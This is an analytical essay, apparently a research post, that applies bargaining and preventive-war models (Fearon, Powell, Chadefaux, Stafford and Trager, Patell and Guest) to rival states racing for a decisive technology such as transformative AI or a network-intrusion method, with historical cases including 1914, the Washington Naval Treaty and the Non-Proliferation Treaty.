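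Grossman's explanation is that the Nazis were likely to win a conflict, had little to lose from one and cared enormously about the prize. A high QB and a low CB/β make the first inequality harder to satisfy, but not impossible. If CB/β were zero and QB and ρ were both 0.9, the inequality would still hold if CA/α was at least 0.1, because opponents with that much to lose would rather make concessions than fight. But they would have had to concede at least nine tenths of what was in dispute. So the model explains why any bargain would have been terrible for the Nazis' opponents, but not quite why none was possible.

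The German case also does not fit well with the assumption that each side's chance of winning a conflict stays fixed. After Hitler became chancellor, the Nazis gained control of the Prussian police, and Goebbels noted with pleasure that they could now use all the resources of the state. Taking office made the Nazis stronger, and winning the race would do the same for A.

### Two rivals and a moving balance

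Weingast's argument depends on several parties being able to combine against a violator. Even the basic setting in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) has three parties, a ruler and two citizens. If A and B are the only powers that matter, B has nobody to coordinate with. But restraint can still hold in Grossman's two-party model, because the victim can fight back alone. Restraint between A and B can therefore hold without a coalition, as long as B keeps a fair chance in a conflict.

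B needs help once that chance has gone. Other states have a reason to provide it if they think they are next, but A can offer them a share of the gains, as the government did with the second group in the example above. Each state may also leave the work to the others. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, call this free-riding one of the two fundamental dilemmas of federal systems, and a loose coalition of states would probably suffer from it at least as much. But the coalition's members wouldn't have to match A's strength. Hadfield and Weingast note that some defenders of international law rely on reputation and on excluding offenders from cooperation, which could hurt a leader that still needed to trade.

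Grossman's result depends heavily on B's chances being the same after a breach as before it. Suppose the parties are evenly matched, the cost ratios are 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and A's average share is 0.5. A then respects a limit XA if XA + 4.5 is at least 1 + 9 × (0.5 − 0.1), which is 4.6, so any limit of 0.1 or more is credible. If the breach itself raised A's chance of winning to 0.9, for example by wrecking B's command systems, XA + 4.5 would have to be at least 1 + 9 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 8.2. No limit would be credible, because XA can't exceed 1. Even a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 would be enough to stop limits from working. This matters more for an intrusion method than for most abuses of office, because the method's first use might disarm B.

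Conflict may also cost A less than the model suggests. Grossman assumes that both sides bear the costs of conflict again in every period, but he notes that a single conflict could settle the dispute for good. The costs would then arise only once and would have to be much larger to deter anyone. For evenly matched parties with equal cost ratios, each side's one-off cost would have to be about 0.26 of a full period's prize at ρ = 0.9, ten times the earlier figure. The required cost never falls below a quarter of the prize, however patient the parties are. If A could win silently in an afternoon, its costs might be close to zero. The agreement would then depend on B's losses alone, which would have to make B accept worse terms.

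The model also assumes that both parties know QA. If A and B disagree about it, they may disagree about which terms are acceptable. If they agree but QA changes, the acceptable range moves with it. With cost ratios of 0.1, the range for A's share is 0.4 to 0.6 at even strength and 0.8 to 1 when A would win 90 per cent of conflicts, so no fixed share is acceptable in both cases. If each side expects the current balance to last, the same terms can remain acceptable after QA changes only if the change is no larger than CA/α + CB/β, which is 20 percentage points here.

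Mittal and Weingast allow for such changes in what Law & Liberty calls the adaptation condition. A lasting constitution must be able to adjust to shocks, which in their examples include new technology. For A and B, that would mean renegotiating after a breakthrough, when A can ask for more. B would then have to make concessions to a stronger A and trust it not to demand the rest later. Southern slaveholders, with the West Indies in mind, had refused to trust the North in this way.

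## The view that shifting power defeats the promise

Suppose B learns that A will have a working intrusion method within a year. B is still the stronger state and would probably win a war today. A promises to ask for nothing more once the method works. Both governments know exactly how strong each is now and will be next year. B may attack anyway. This is the pessimists' strongest case because the attack doesn't require either government to be mistaken about anything.

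Fearon argues that once A has the method, B will prefer making concessions to fighting, so A can get more simply by asking. A will then be tempted to ask, whatever its motives are today. B can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it is still strong. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack by A. He adds that B also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than make concessions, A would gain no leverage and B would have no need to attack now. But B can't, because by next year making concessions will be its better choice.

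Fearon's main illustration is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise never to push hard enough in the Balkans to endanger Austria-Hungary. Fearon thinks this promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, since Austria would have had to put up with a bolder Russian policy once Russia was stronger. He doesn't claim this problem caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down, and their fear of decline made them readier to risk war.

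Better information wouldn't necessarily help. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell points out that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer of his aims and therefore less willing to settle with him.

### Why conceding everything today may not be enough

While A is still weak, it could try to appease B, for example by giving up the strait this year. Powell's model shows when this fails.

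Suppose A and B divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in every period. War permanently destroys a fraction c of the flow, and the winner keeps the rest forever. B would win a war with probability p1 today and p2 from the next period on. As before, δ is the discount factor.

If B attacks now, it can expect (1 − c)p1 in every period. If it waits, the most it can get this period is the whole flow, 1. From then on A won't accept less than it could expect from fighting, which is (1 − c)(1 − p2) per period, so B gets at most what remains. B therefore attacks if

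(1 − c)p1/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (1 − c)(1 − p2)]/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

(1 − c)[p1 + δ(1 − p2)] > 1.

With δ = 0.95, c = 0.1 and p1 = 0.6, B attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall below roughly 0.46. Suppose it will fall to 0.4. Attacking now is worth 0.54 per period to B, or 10.8 in total. If B waits, it gets at most 1 now, which is everything A can offer this period, and 0.46 in each later period. That totals about 9.7, or about 1.1 less than attacking. A could make up the difference only by giving B more in later periods, and by then A will be strong enough to refuse.

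The 0.46 threshold applies if A, once strong, takes only what it could get by fighting and leaves B the rest. In Fearon's version, A demands as much as B will tolerate, so B gets only (1 − c)p2 per period. B then attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall below about 0.57, a drop of 3 percentage points instead of 14. Between 0.46 and 0.57, whether B attacks depends on how A will behave when it is strong, so a promise of restraint could prevent a war in that range. In Fearon's model, B can only submit or fight, and nothing holds A to such a promise. A punishment short of war, such as cutting off trade, might hold A to it. Below 0.46, no such punishment is enough, because A would have to accept less than it could take by force.

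Whether B attacks depends heavily on how much of the flow a war would destroy. If a war would destroy only 2 per cent, B would attack whenever it expected its chance of winning to fall below about 0.56, even on the assumptions most favourable to peace. If a war would destroy more than about 36 per cent, B wouldn't attack even if its chance of winning were about to fall to zero.

### Coups, surprise attacks and temporary leads

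Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, derives a more general condition. Conflict is unavoidable if the amount one side could secure by force is about to grow by more than the two sides save by not fighting. That saving is everything they have to divide, now and later, minus what each could secure by force. In the example, the total is 20, of which B could secure 10.8 today and A 7.2, so peace saves 2. If B's chance of winning falls to 0.4, A will be able to secure 10.8 next period, which is worth about 10.3 today. A's gain of about 3.1 exceeds the saving of 2, so no peaceful division can accommodate it.

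Powell finds this pattern in several seemingly unrelated models. In one, by Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs and a coup is worthwhile for the rich only during an economic crisis. The poor would promise low taxes to prevent a coup, but they would have no reason to keep taxes low after the crisis, so the rich stage one while the crisis lasts. In Fearon's model of civil war, rebels keep fighting because the government is only temporarily weak and would take back its concessions once it recovered. De Figueiredo's weaker group, which entrenches its programme when it happens to win office, is another example.

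The rebels and the coup plotters are in much the same position as a side whose technological lead won't last. Suppose A already has the method and would win a war with probability 0.9, but expects B to catch up. A is then the declining side, so the same inequality applies to it. With δ = 0.95 and c = 0.1, A attacks unless it expects its chance of winning to stay above about 0.78, so it attacks if it expects B to draw level.

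This reverses the argument from taking turns, because B's coming turn now gives A a reason to act. The models differ because war permanently settles the division in Powell's, whereas a party that raises tariffs still has to face the next election. So a temporary leader has reason to hold back if exploiting the lead would leave the rival's prospects largely intact, and reason to attack if doing so could settle matters permanently.

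None of this contradicts the basic condition for restraint. Patient parties can sustain cooperation when the same situation repeats forever, and Powell shows that his condition can never hold in that setting. It can hold only when the situation changes over time.

Powell also treats first-strike advantages as a case of shifting power. A state that decides to bargain gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. For very patient states, peace breaks down if striking first instead of second raises the chance of winning by more than c/(1 − c), which is about 0.11 when c is 0.1. In the example, this is also the smallest fall in power that provokes a preventive attack when δ is close to 1. Powell adds that there are always agreements both sides would prefer to war, however large the advantage of surprise, but the two sides have no way to commit to one.

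Rivals may also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the result was a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. But Fearon later found, in work that Powell discusses, that concessions of this kind needn't lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. In that case the weaker side keeps giving ground. War requires a jump in the balance, such as the loss of a mountain pass would cause. If the side that wants change can dictate terms, almost any jump is enough for patient states, but if the other side can, the jump must be at least c/(1 − c). An intrusion method that suddenly starts to work could easily cause such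 a jump.

### Does the shift have to be fast?

Powell doubts that economic growth alone shifts the military balance quickly enough to cause war in this way, although he admits that plausible numbers for such simple models are hard to find. A technological breakthrough might shift it much faster. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to the race for artificial superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

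Speed may not be essential, however. The political scientist Colin Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, argues that slow shifts can be enough if they persist. The example can be extended to show why. Suppose B's chance of winning declines gradually and reaches pn after n periods, and suppose A gives B the whole flow in the meantime. Peace still can't last if

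(1 − c)[p1 + δⁿ(1 − pn)] > 1.

With δ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, a decline of one percentage point in a single period is harmless, because the left side is only about 0.91. But if the decline continues for thirty periods, from 0.6 to 0.3, the left side just exceeds 1, which means that B's losses after the thirtieth period outweigh the benefit of getting everything for thirty periods. At δ = 0.95 the same decline wouldn't cause a war, so this danger applies mainly to states that put a high value on the future. The calculation shows that the peace has to break down at some point, but not that B attacks at once.

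Many long shifts in power have nevertheless ended peacefully. Britain gave way to the United States in the Western Hemisphere during the nineteenth century, and Japan's rapid growth in the 1980s did not lead to war. These cases suggest that a declining state often has better options than attacking. They don't refute the model, since the losses from a war might have been too great, or the change in military strength too small, for it to predict one.

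Powell describes another danger that requires no shift in power. A and B may both have to spend heavily forever to deter each other, and one of them may decide that a war would be cheaper. Even if attacking gives no advantage, at least one very patient state prefers war when war would destroy a smaller share of the flow than the two together spend on arms. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If a pact left both sides free to develop intrusion methods, A and B would similarly have to keep spending to defend their networks.

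### How the fighting ends

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 of which ended short of total military victory. Yet if a commitment problem causes a war, the war should continue until one side is destroyed, because the losing side has no more reason to trust the winner than it had before. They therefore ask what the fighting in those 67 wars had resolved.

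In the model, two sides bargain over everything they have left and then decide whether to fight. Each battle reduces both sides' resources and may ruin one of them, in which case the other takes what remains. If one side attacks by surprise, only the other risks ruin.

In an invented example, each side loses 1 unit in every battle, and each battle ruins one side with probability 0.2. If 13 units are left, an equal peace gives side A 6.5. A surprise attack would leave 11 units. A would get all 11 with probability 0.2, and otherwise the two sides would make peace at 5.5 each. A therefore expects 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 6.6 from attacking, so peace fails. If 15 units are left, a surprise attack would leave 13, and both sides know that if neither is ruined, they will fight again before making peace, with each expecting to end up with 5.5. A now expects 0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 7 from attacking,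 which is less than the 7.5 it gets from peace, so peace holds.

A surprise attack is therefore worthwhile when the victim would soon make peace afterwards. B might threaten to fight on for years, but A won't believe this if both of them would rather settle. Fighting eventually solves the problem by destroying so much that another surprise attack isn't worthwhile, and it occasionally creates chances for peace before then. By the time they settle, each side may be worse off than if it had conceded the whole prize at the start.

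Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that a large, rapid shift of power isn't enough on its own to cause war, because a credible threat of a long enough fight would deter an attack. This result is partly reassuring, but it also weakens the grim trigger, because A has less reason to keep its promise if it expects B to forgive a breach within a few months.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

A state can choose to build less strength, although the argument so far has taken A's rise as given. Fearon noted that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, turns this into a general objection to the pessimists. In his model, two states bargain over territory and over the resources that determine who would win a war. If they can divide those resources as finely as they like, every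 equilibrium is peaceful, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

In the earlier example, B attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.6 to 0.4. If A instead limits its programme so that B's chance falls only to 0.5, a deal becomes possible that gives B the 10.8 it could expect from war and leaves 9.2 for A. A could expect only 7.2 if B attacked, so it gains by limiting its programme.

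Chadefaux gives many historical examples. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers when the United States was on course to overtake Britain, and it involved scrapping 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community put French and German coal and steel, the basic materials of war, under a common authority. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, Russia helped to restore the balance by compensating Austria with land taken from Poland.

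These cases show that states bargain over power, but not how often the bargaining prevented a war. Britain and the United States might well have stayed at peace without the treaty. Chadefaux replies that their rivalry looked more dangerous at the time, and that the most successful restraint leaves no trace because states never start the build-up that would have alarmed their rivals. His reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test. Restraint also failed in one of his examples. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, but General Joffre later reversed the order, and war followed within days.

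Chadefaux himself discusses several obstacles, and most of them apply to A and B. One is that a state can't easily give up knowledge the way it can scrap ships. He answers that knowledge matters mainly in combination with material resources, which the parties can limit. Limiting resources would work if A's method needed a huge computing centre, but much less well if it fitted on a laptop. Another obstacle is that some capabilities can't be divided. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or doesn't, and there may be no halfway point that leaves both sides safe.

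A state may also be unable to limit its strength without limiting its wealth. In Chadefaux's example, China might not give up economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. He shows that war becomes possible in such cases if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state then refuses large sacrifices now for later gains. If A slows down to reassure B, it also becomes weaker against C, which may be worse for A than fighting B. Finally, concessions can endanger leaders at home. A would-be assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930 after he signed the treaty that followed the Washington one.

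The model also leaves out what happens when A starts building again. It has only two periods. The division of resources agreed in the first determines strength in the second, and then the game ends. A real limit would have to last, and B would have to notice a secret programme before it changed the balance. So A's promise not to build also has to be self-enforcing. This promise has the advantage that A would break it while still relatively weak, when B can respond.

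Chadefaux's solution requires A to stop short of the full method, or at least to develop it more slowly, whereas the agreement A and B signed left their research free. But a limit on development can work together with a promise about use. If A is free to build whatever it likes and B's chance is heading for 0.4, a promise about use is worthless. If A stops while B's chance is still 0.5, B can accept the deal provided that A also shows some restraint afterwards. To make B safe without any promise about use, A would have to stop while B's chance was still about 0.57, giving up nearly all of its expected gain in strength.

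## The view that the follower's power to resume racing holds the leader to its word

A limit on development could also apply to B, the follower. Suppose A is well ahead in developing the intrusion method. B agrees to stop working on it, and A agrees to share other discoveries as it makes them, such as better ways of securing networks. Nobody can force A to keep sharing, but if A stops, B resumes the race, since it still has its engineers and what A has already shared keeps it close enough to do so.

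*The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines when the follower's threat to resume racing is enough to hold the leader to its word. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use civilian nuclear technology and checks through inspections that they aren't building bombs. Stafford and Trager call the paper preliminary. They chose the numbers in their examples for illustration, so the results show what is possible rather than what is likely.

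### A race towards a milestone

In the model, each side has some number of units of knowledge. In every period, each side decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research produces a new unit with a fixed probability, and it may also cause an accident that harms both sides. The side that knows more then decides how much of its extra knowledge to share, if any.

Each unit yields a benefit of α per period. If only one side has the unit, that side gets the whole benefit; otherwise each side gets half. Sharing a unit therefore reduces the leader's benefit by α/2 per period and raises the follower's by the same amount.

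One of the discoveries will reach a milestone, but nobody knows which. Each one-unit advance of the frontier has the same chance of reaching it. Once someone does, the winner gains τ and the loser loses κ in every period, and neither has any further moves. Stafford and Trager call the milestone transformative AI, although they say the same structure fits other races with a strong incentive to come first.

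Under the agreement, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one unit of older knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a unit or the follower does any research, both return to racing permanently. While the agreement holds, the leader is sure to win, the follower learns without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting.

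Nobody knows how far away the milestone is, and this uncertainty probably matters. If both sides knew that the next discovery would end the race, B would gain nothing more from the agreement and would have a strong reason to break it while it could.

### Why not simply pay the follower?

A single payment fails because B can take the money and resume the race. The problem with regular payments is that A keeps researching while B stands still, so B eventually falls so far behind that it wouldn't race even if A stopped paying.

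Suppose this happens when B is five units behind. At four units, B expects the payments to end after A's next discovery, so it resumes racing while it still has a chance. At three, A can see that B will soon race no matter how much A pays, so A stops paying. The same reasoning applies at two units and at one, so B never accepts the deal. Sharing avoids this because the gap doesn't grow.

Stafford and Trager find that payment can still work for some values, for example when discoveries come so slowly that B can expect payments for a very long time, and that it sometimes works where sharing doesn't. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the milestone is far off. They also mention that A could let B use its technology without revealing how it works. This would presumably have the same weakness as payment, since B would learn little that helped it race.

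### How far behind the follower has to be

In the paper's main example, the discount factor is 0.95, research succeeds with probability 0.4 per period, and α is 0.9. Each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the milestone, and a period of research by either side causes each side an expected accident loss of 0.25. The winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

B would keep researching here even with no hope of winning, because a period of research brings it expected knowledge worth about 3.4 and losses of 1.25, including those from accidents. So only an agreement can stop the race, and Stafford and Trager find that an agreement holds only if B is exactly two units behind. B would break it if it were one unit behind, and A would break it if B were three or more units behind.

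In the model, if A withholds one discovery, it keeps 0.45 per period forever, which is worth 9. Even if B could never win, the race that followed would reduce A's payoff by nearly 7, because B would cause accidents and learn slightly faster than under the agreement. A would therefore gain about 2 by cheating a rival that could not win. But winning is worth 5 per period more than losing, or 100 in total, so A keeps sharing if B would have more than about a 3 per cent chance of winning a resumed race. B saves about 10 by leaving the research to A, so it does not resume racing if its chance of winning is below about 10 per cent.

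The table gives B's chances of winning, with later wins counting for less. If A breaks the agreement, B starts the race one unit further behind, because A has kept a discovery to itself.

| Units B is behind | B's chance if B breaks the agreement | B's chance if A breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 8% | B breaks it |
| 2 | 8% | 4% | Both keep it |
| 3 | 4% | 2.5% | A breaks it |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It depends on α being in a middle range. If ordinary discoveries are worth little (below about 0.33 in this example), B gives up on its own when it is far enough behind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* earlier found a similar pattern, in which firms compete hard when nearly even and drop out when a rival gets far enough ahead. If discoveries are worth too much, no gap prevents a race. And if accidents are harmful enough,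 A may keep sharing with a very distant B just to stop it from experimenting.

The other conditions they give for the effect are that discoveries come often, that each is unlikely to reach the milestone, and that losing is much worse than winning. The last is surprising, since higher stakes might seem to make rivals harder to reconcile. But when they lower the loser's loss from 4 to 1, at every gap B would let A win and A no longer fears the race enough to share.

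### What happens after A wins

In the main example, B accepts an agreement that makes A's victory certain, and B loses 4 in every period afterwards. B's threat to resume racing holds A to its promise to share, but the threat no longer works once A has reached the milestone, so it cannot enforce a promise not to exploit the lead after that point. Stafford and Trager say that their model does not cover limits on how the winner uses the technology.

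A and B could add a second promise, that whoever wins will spare the loser. If both believed it, κ would fall, and the example suggests that A might then stop sharing. The two promises can therefore conflict. This may not be a disaster, because the resulting race would have less at stake, but racing would bring back the accidents.

The model also leaves out war and sabotage, which Stafford and Trager list among possible extensions. Reaching the milestone would suddenly make A more powerful, so Powell's condition implies that B might prefer to attack before A gets there.

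### When one side can't see the other

So far each side has known exactly what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager also study two versions in which one side doesn't.

In the first, B can research in secret. A would notice only an accident or B making extensive use of knowledge that A hadn't shared, so B can't benefit from its secret discoveries until it reveals them. Cheating is still tempting, because A's help keeps B from falling further behind if its research goes badly. For some parameter values B cheats, and A, expecting this, refuses to share. But B complies if, for instance, the milestone is many periods away or accidents are likely or damaging. For some values B would comply even if A couldn't detect cheating, because the chance of winning wouldn't justify the research.

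In the second version, A can see whether B is researching, but B can't see whether A has discovered anything. A therefore promises to share one unit at fixed intervals instead of one per discovery. Suppose A makes a discovery in a quarter of all periods and shares one unit every four periods. On average the gap stays the same. But A will discover nothing in about 32 per cent of these four-period intervals, which narrows the gap, and make two or more discoveries in about 26 per cent, which widens it. After enough bad luck A has nothing left to share. B can't tell this from cheating, so the agreement ends. Stafford and Trager still find values at which both sides keep such an agreement for as long as it lasts.

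These results cover some uncertainty about relative strength. In the first version A doesn't know how close B is, and in the second B doesn't know how far ahead A is. The paper doesn't combine the two, though A and B may well be equally ignorant of each other's position. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can usually hide a discovery only by not making money from it. This is reassuring about commercial software, but less so about an intrusion method, which A would want to keep secret anyway.

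More recent models let both rivals slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the threat of returning to racing can sustain a slower pace even if each side detects a breach only after a delay. But if racing isn't dangerous enough, the threat fails however short the delay. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg (2026) finds that very noisy monitoring can make endless racing self-enforcing.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

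Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, whose final text the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should forbid the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to being permanently divided from the nuclear powers. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of the objectors could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers then revised the draft to commit all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear energy. The final version also requires the nuclear states to give up their own weapons eventually but sets no date.

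Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. Some states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, while most were far enough away for civilian help to be a good exchange. Dane Swango, whom they cite, disagrees, arguing that the United States hadn't committed itself to helping states that renounced weapons. The United States was also willing to help some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the offer was essential in persuading other states to accept the treaty, which seems right whatever the US government intended.

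The outcome looks good for the treaty, but it is hard to tell how much the treaty contributed to it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about forty could build them. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that only North Korea has withdrawn and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But the states that never wanted a bomb were probably also the most willing to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 statistical studies reached varied results, and raises the question of whether the effect can be identified at all.

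Some of these states also held back because they relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, and others because they feared sanctions. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, considers sanctions especially threatening to a country that depends on nuclear power. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In the 1970s the United States also succeeded, wholly or partly, in blocking exports of bomb-related technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or in attaching stricter safeguards to those exports.

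In these examples, leaders hold followers to their word. Stafford and Trager's argument also depends on followers holding leaders to theirs, and the evidence for that is weaker. The followers' ability to build bombs probably helped them win the offer of civilian technology. But it has not made the nuclear states keep their promise to disarm, which is the part of the treaty closest to giving up a lead. More than half a century later, all five nuclear states recognised by the treaty still have their weapons.

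### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

If sharing helps the follower with the research it has given up, the agreement defeats its own purpose. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) concludes that this happened with nuclear technology, where even seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, made states more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them.

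Miller disagrees, at least about nuclear power. He finds that countries with a power reactor in operation or under construction weren't significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries with such programmes never sought weapons. Of the 17 countries that did so from 1954 onwards, ten had an energy programme during the attempt, but only five of them had one before the attempt began, and only Argentina already had a reactor running. He argues that an energy programme attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, so a state that wants a bomb may do better without such a programme. Israel, for instance, secretly built a reactor with French help.

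The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a country can receive civilian nuclear help without having an energy programme. Miller's table lists Iraq and Libya as countries that sought weapons without an energy programme, but both received civilian help. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of Fuhrmann's later book, Libya received it from the Soviet Union between 1975 and 1986, and Iraq from France, Italy and Brazil between 1975 and 1981. So Miller gives good reason to think that power stations seldom lead to bombs, but not that civilian help is harmless. Fuhrmann's result may be partly due to states asking for help because they already wanted a bomb.

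For A and B, Miller's argument suggests sharing things that B can use only with inspectors present and supplies arriving from A. Unfortunately, the help that is safest for A also gives B the least power to hold A to its word, because it weakens B's threat to resume racing. For example, a country that depends on imported reactor fuel has a lot to lose by leaving the agreement, and the fuel doesn't bring it much closer to building its own bomb.

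### What A can share without arming B

A might also refuse to share for fear of losing its lead, although in the model A hands over only older knowledge and stays the same distance ahead. If the lead did narrow, B would be more likely than A to break the agreement, because B would have a better chance of winning.

The more serious worry is that B could put the knowledge to military use in the meantime. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models two countries that divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. Better technology lets the follower produce more of both. The leader could gain from this because there would be more to win in a conflict, but both sides also arm more heavily. The leader blocks a transfer when the gap is large, conflict is likely enough and the follower has limited ability to absorb the technology.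 Patent data from 1995 to 2018 fit this pattern, with fewer transfers from leaders to followers where there was conflict or a wide gap. The model has only one period, so B can't threaten to resume a race, but it includes the military use of shared technology, which Stafford and Trager's model leaves out.

This problem is more serious if A cannot separate the dangerous line of research from the rest. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Katzke and Futerman summarise, argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is used throughout the economy. Network security is a hard case because discovering how to protect a system often reveals how to attack one.

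Safety devices are easier to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this as a case of a leader sharing technology out of self-interest. But if A would share a device anyway, B gains nothing extra by staying out of the race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also finds, in a companion model, that making a technology safer can lead states to deploy more dangerous versions of it.

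### Measuring the gap

In the main example, the agreement fails if B is one unit closer or one unit further behind than the agreement requires. Other values allow a wider range of distances, but A and B would still need to know roughly how far apart they are, which rivals may be unable to verify. B also has a reason to exaggerate its progress, since A shares only with a rival that might win.

Real knowledge doesn't come in units. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) criticises Stafford and Trager's treatment on this point, arguing that knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for drawing conclusions from it. B might receive all of A's papers and be unable to use half of them. Stafford and Trager set aside the problem of measuring knowledge, but suggest that A could hand over all its research up to a certain date.

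*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. If A always hands over everything older than six months, the calendar lag stays at six months, but the catch-up time can grow. B's threat to resume racing depends on the catch-up time. In the model, B can resume research at full strength whenever it likes, but real laboratories lose people and skills when they stop work. After ten years of reading A's results, B might need two years to cover what A did in the last six months, and A could then stop sharing with little to fear.

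## The view that a leader can bind itself

The arrangements discussed so far rely on B, B's allies or A's own supporters punishing a breach. A could also arrange its own punishment for a breach, or give up the means of exploiting its lead. It would do this before it gets far ahead, while it still needs B's trust.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could bind itself. They suppose that American developers might build AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work well before anyone else does. Other governments might fear that this would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will and keep its position indefinitely. Even if such an advantage is impossible, fear of it could provoke a preventive attack. The United States would promise only not to threaten its rivals' survival. This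 is narrower than the promise between A and B, because A could take the disputed strait without threatening B's survival.

Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. Domination might be worth so much that any loss A can accept today looks trivial by comparison, especially if the technology also makes A far richer. A's aims may also change, because new leaders take over or power changes the existing ones.

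### A game of reassurance

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's model of how states show that they are willing to fight. In their version, A wants to show the opposite. Only A knows whether it is restrained, meaning it gains nothing from dominating B, or aggressive. A first sends a signal, which may lower its own payoff. B then decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit its position. If A holds back, both sides get 0, except that A still bears any loss from its signal.

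In an invented example, each side would lose 10 in a war. B would lose 100 if A exploited its lead, and an aggressive A would gain 60 from doing so. B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is aggressive. Without a signal, B expects to lose 30 by waiting and 10 by attacking, so it attacks, even though there is a 70 per cent chance that A would have left it alone. B would wait if the chance of exploitation were below 10 per cent.

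A can tie its hands by accepting a penalty that applies only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty is at least 60, even an aggressive A gains nothing by exploiting its lead, so B can safely wait without knowing which kind of rival it faces. If the penalty is 50, an aggressive A still gains 10 by breaking its promise, so B faces the same 30 per cent risk as before and attacks.

This all-or-nothing result arises partly because the game has only one kind of aggressive leader. Suppose instead that B thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that A would gain 20 from domination and a 5 per cent chance that it would gain 60. A penalty of 20 then cuts the risk of exploitation from 30 per cent to 5 per cent, which is enough to prevent the war. A modest penalty may therefore help if B mainly fears an A that would gain relatively little from domination.

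A sunk cost is one that A pays at the start, whatever it does later. Spending money to prove one's sincerity can work when honest senders gain more from being believed, but here aggressive senders gain more. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would pay up to 70, because it avoids the same war and then gains 60 from domination. An aggressive A will therefore copy any sunk cost that a restrained A is willing to pay. In this game, if A burned 40 to prove its goodwill, it would reveal that it was aggressive, because a restrained A would pay no more than 10.

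A also pays installment costs whatever it does, but it pays them later, as with the upkeep of a foreign military base. They fail for the same reason. With reducible costs, A pays at the start and recovers the money if it behaves well, as with a deposit. The table shows what an aggressive A would end up with if each kind of cost were set at 60.

| Kind of cost | If B attacks | If A exploits its lead | If A holds back |
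|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunk | −70 | 0 | −60 |
| Installment | −10 | 0 | −60 |
| Reducible | −70 | 0 | 0 |

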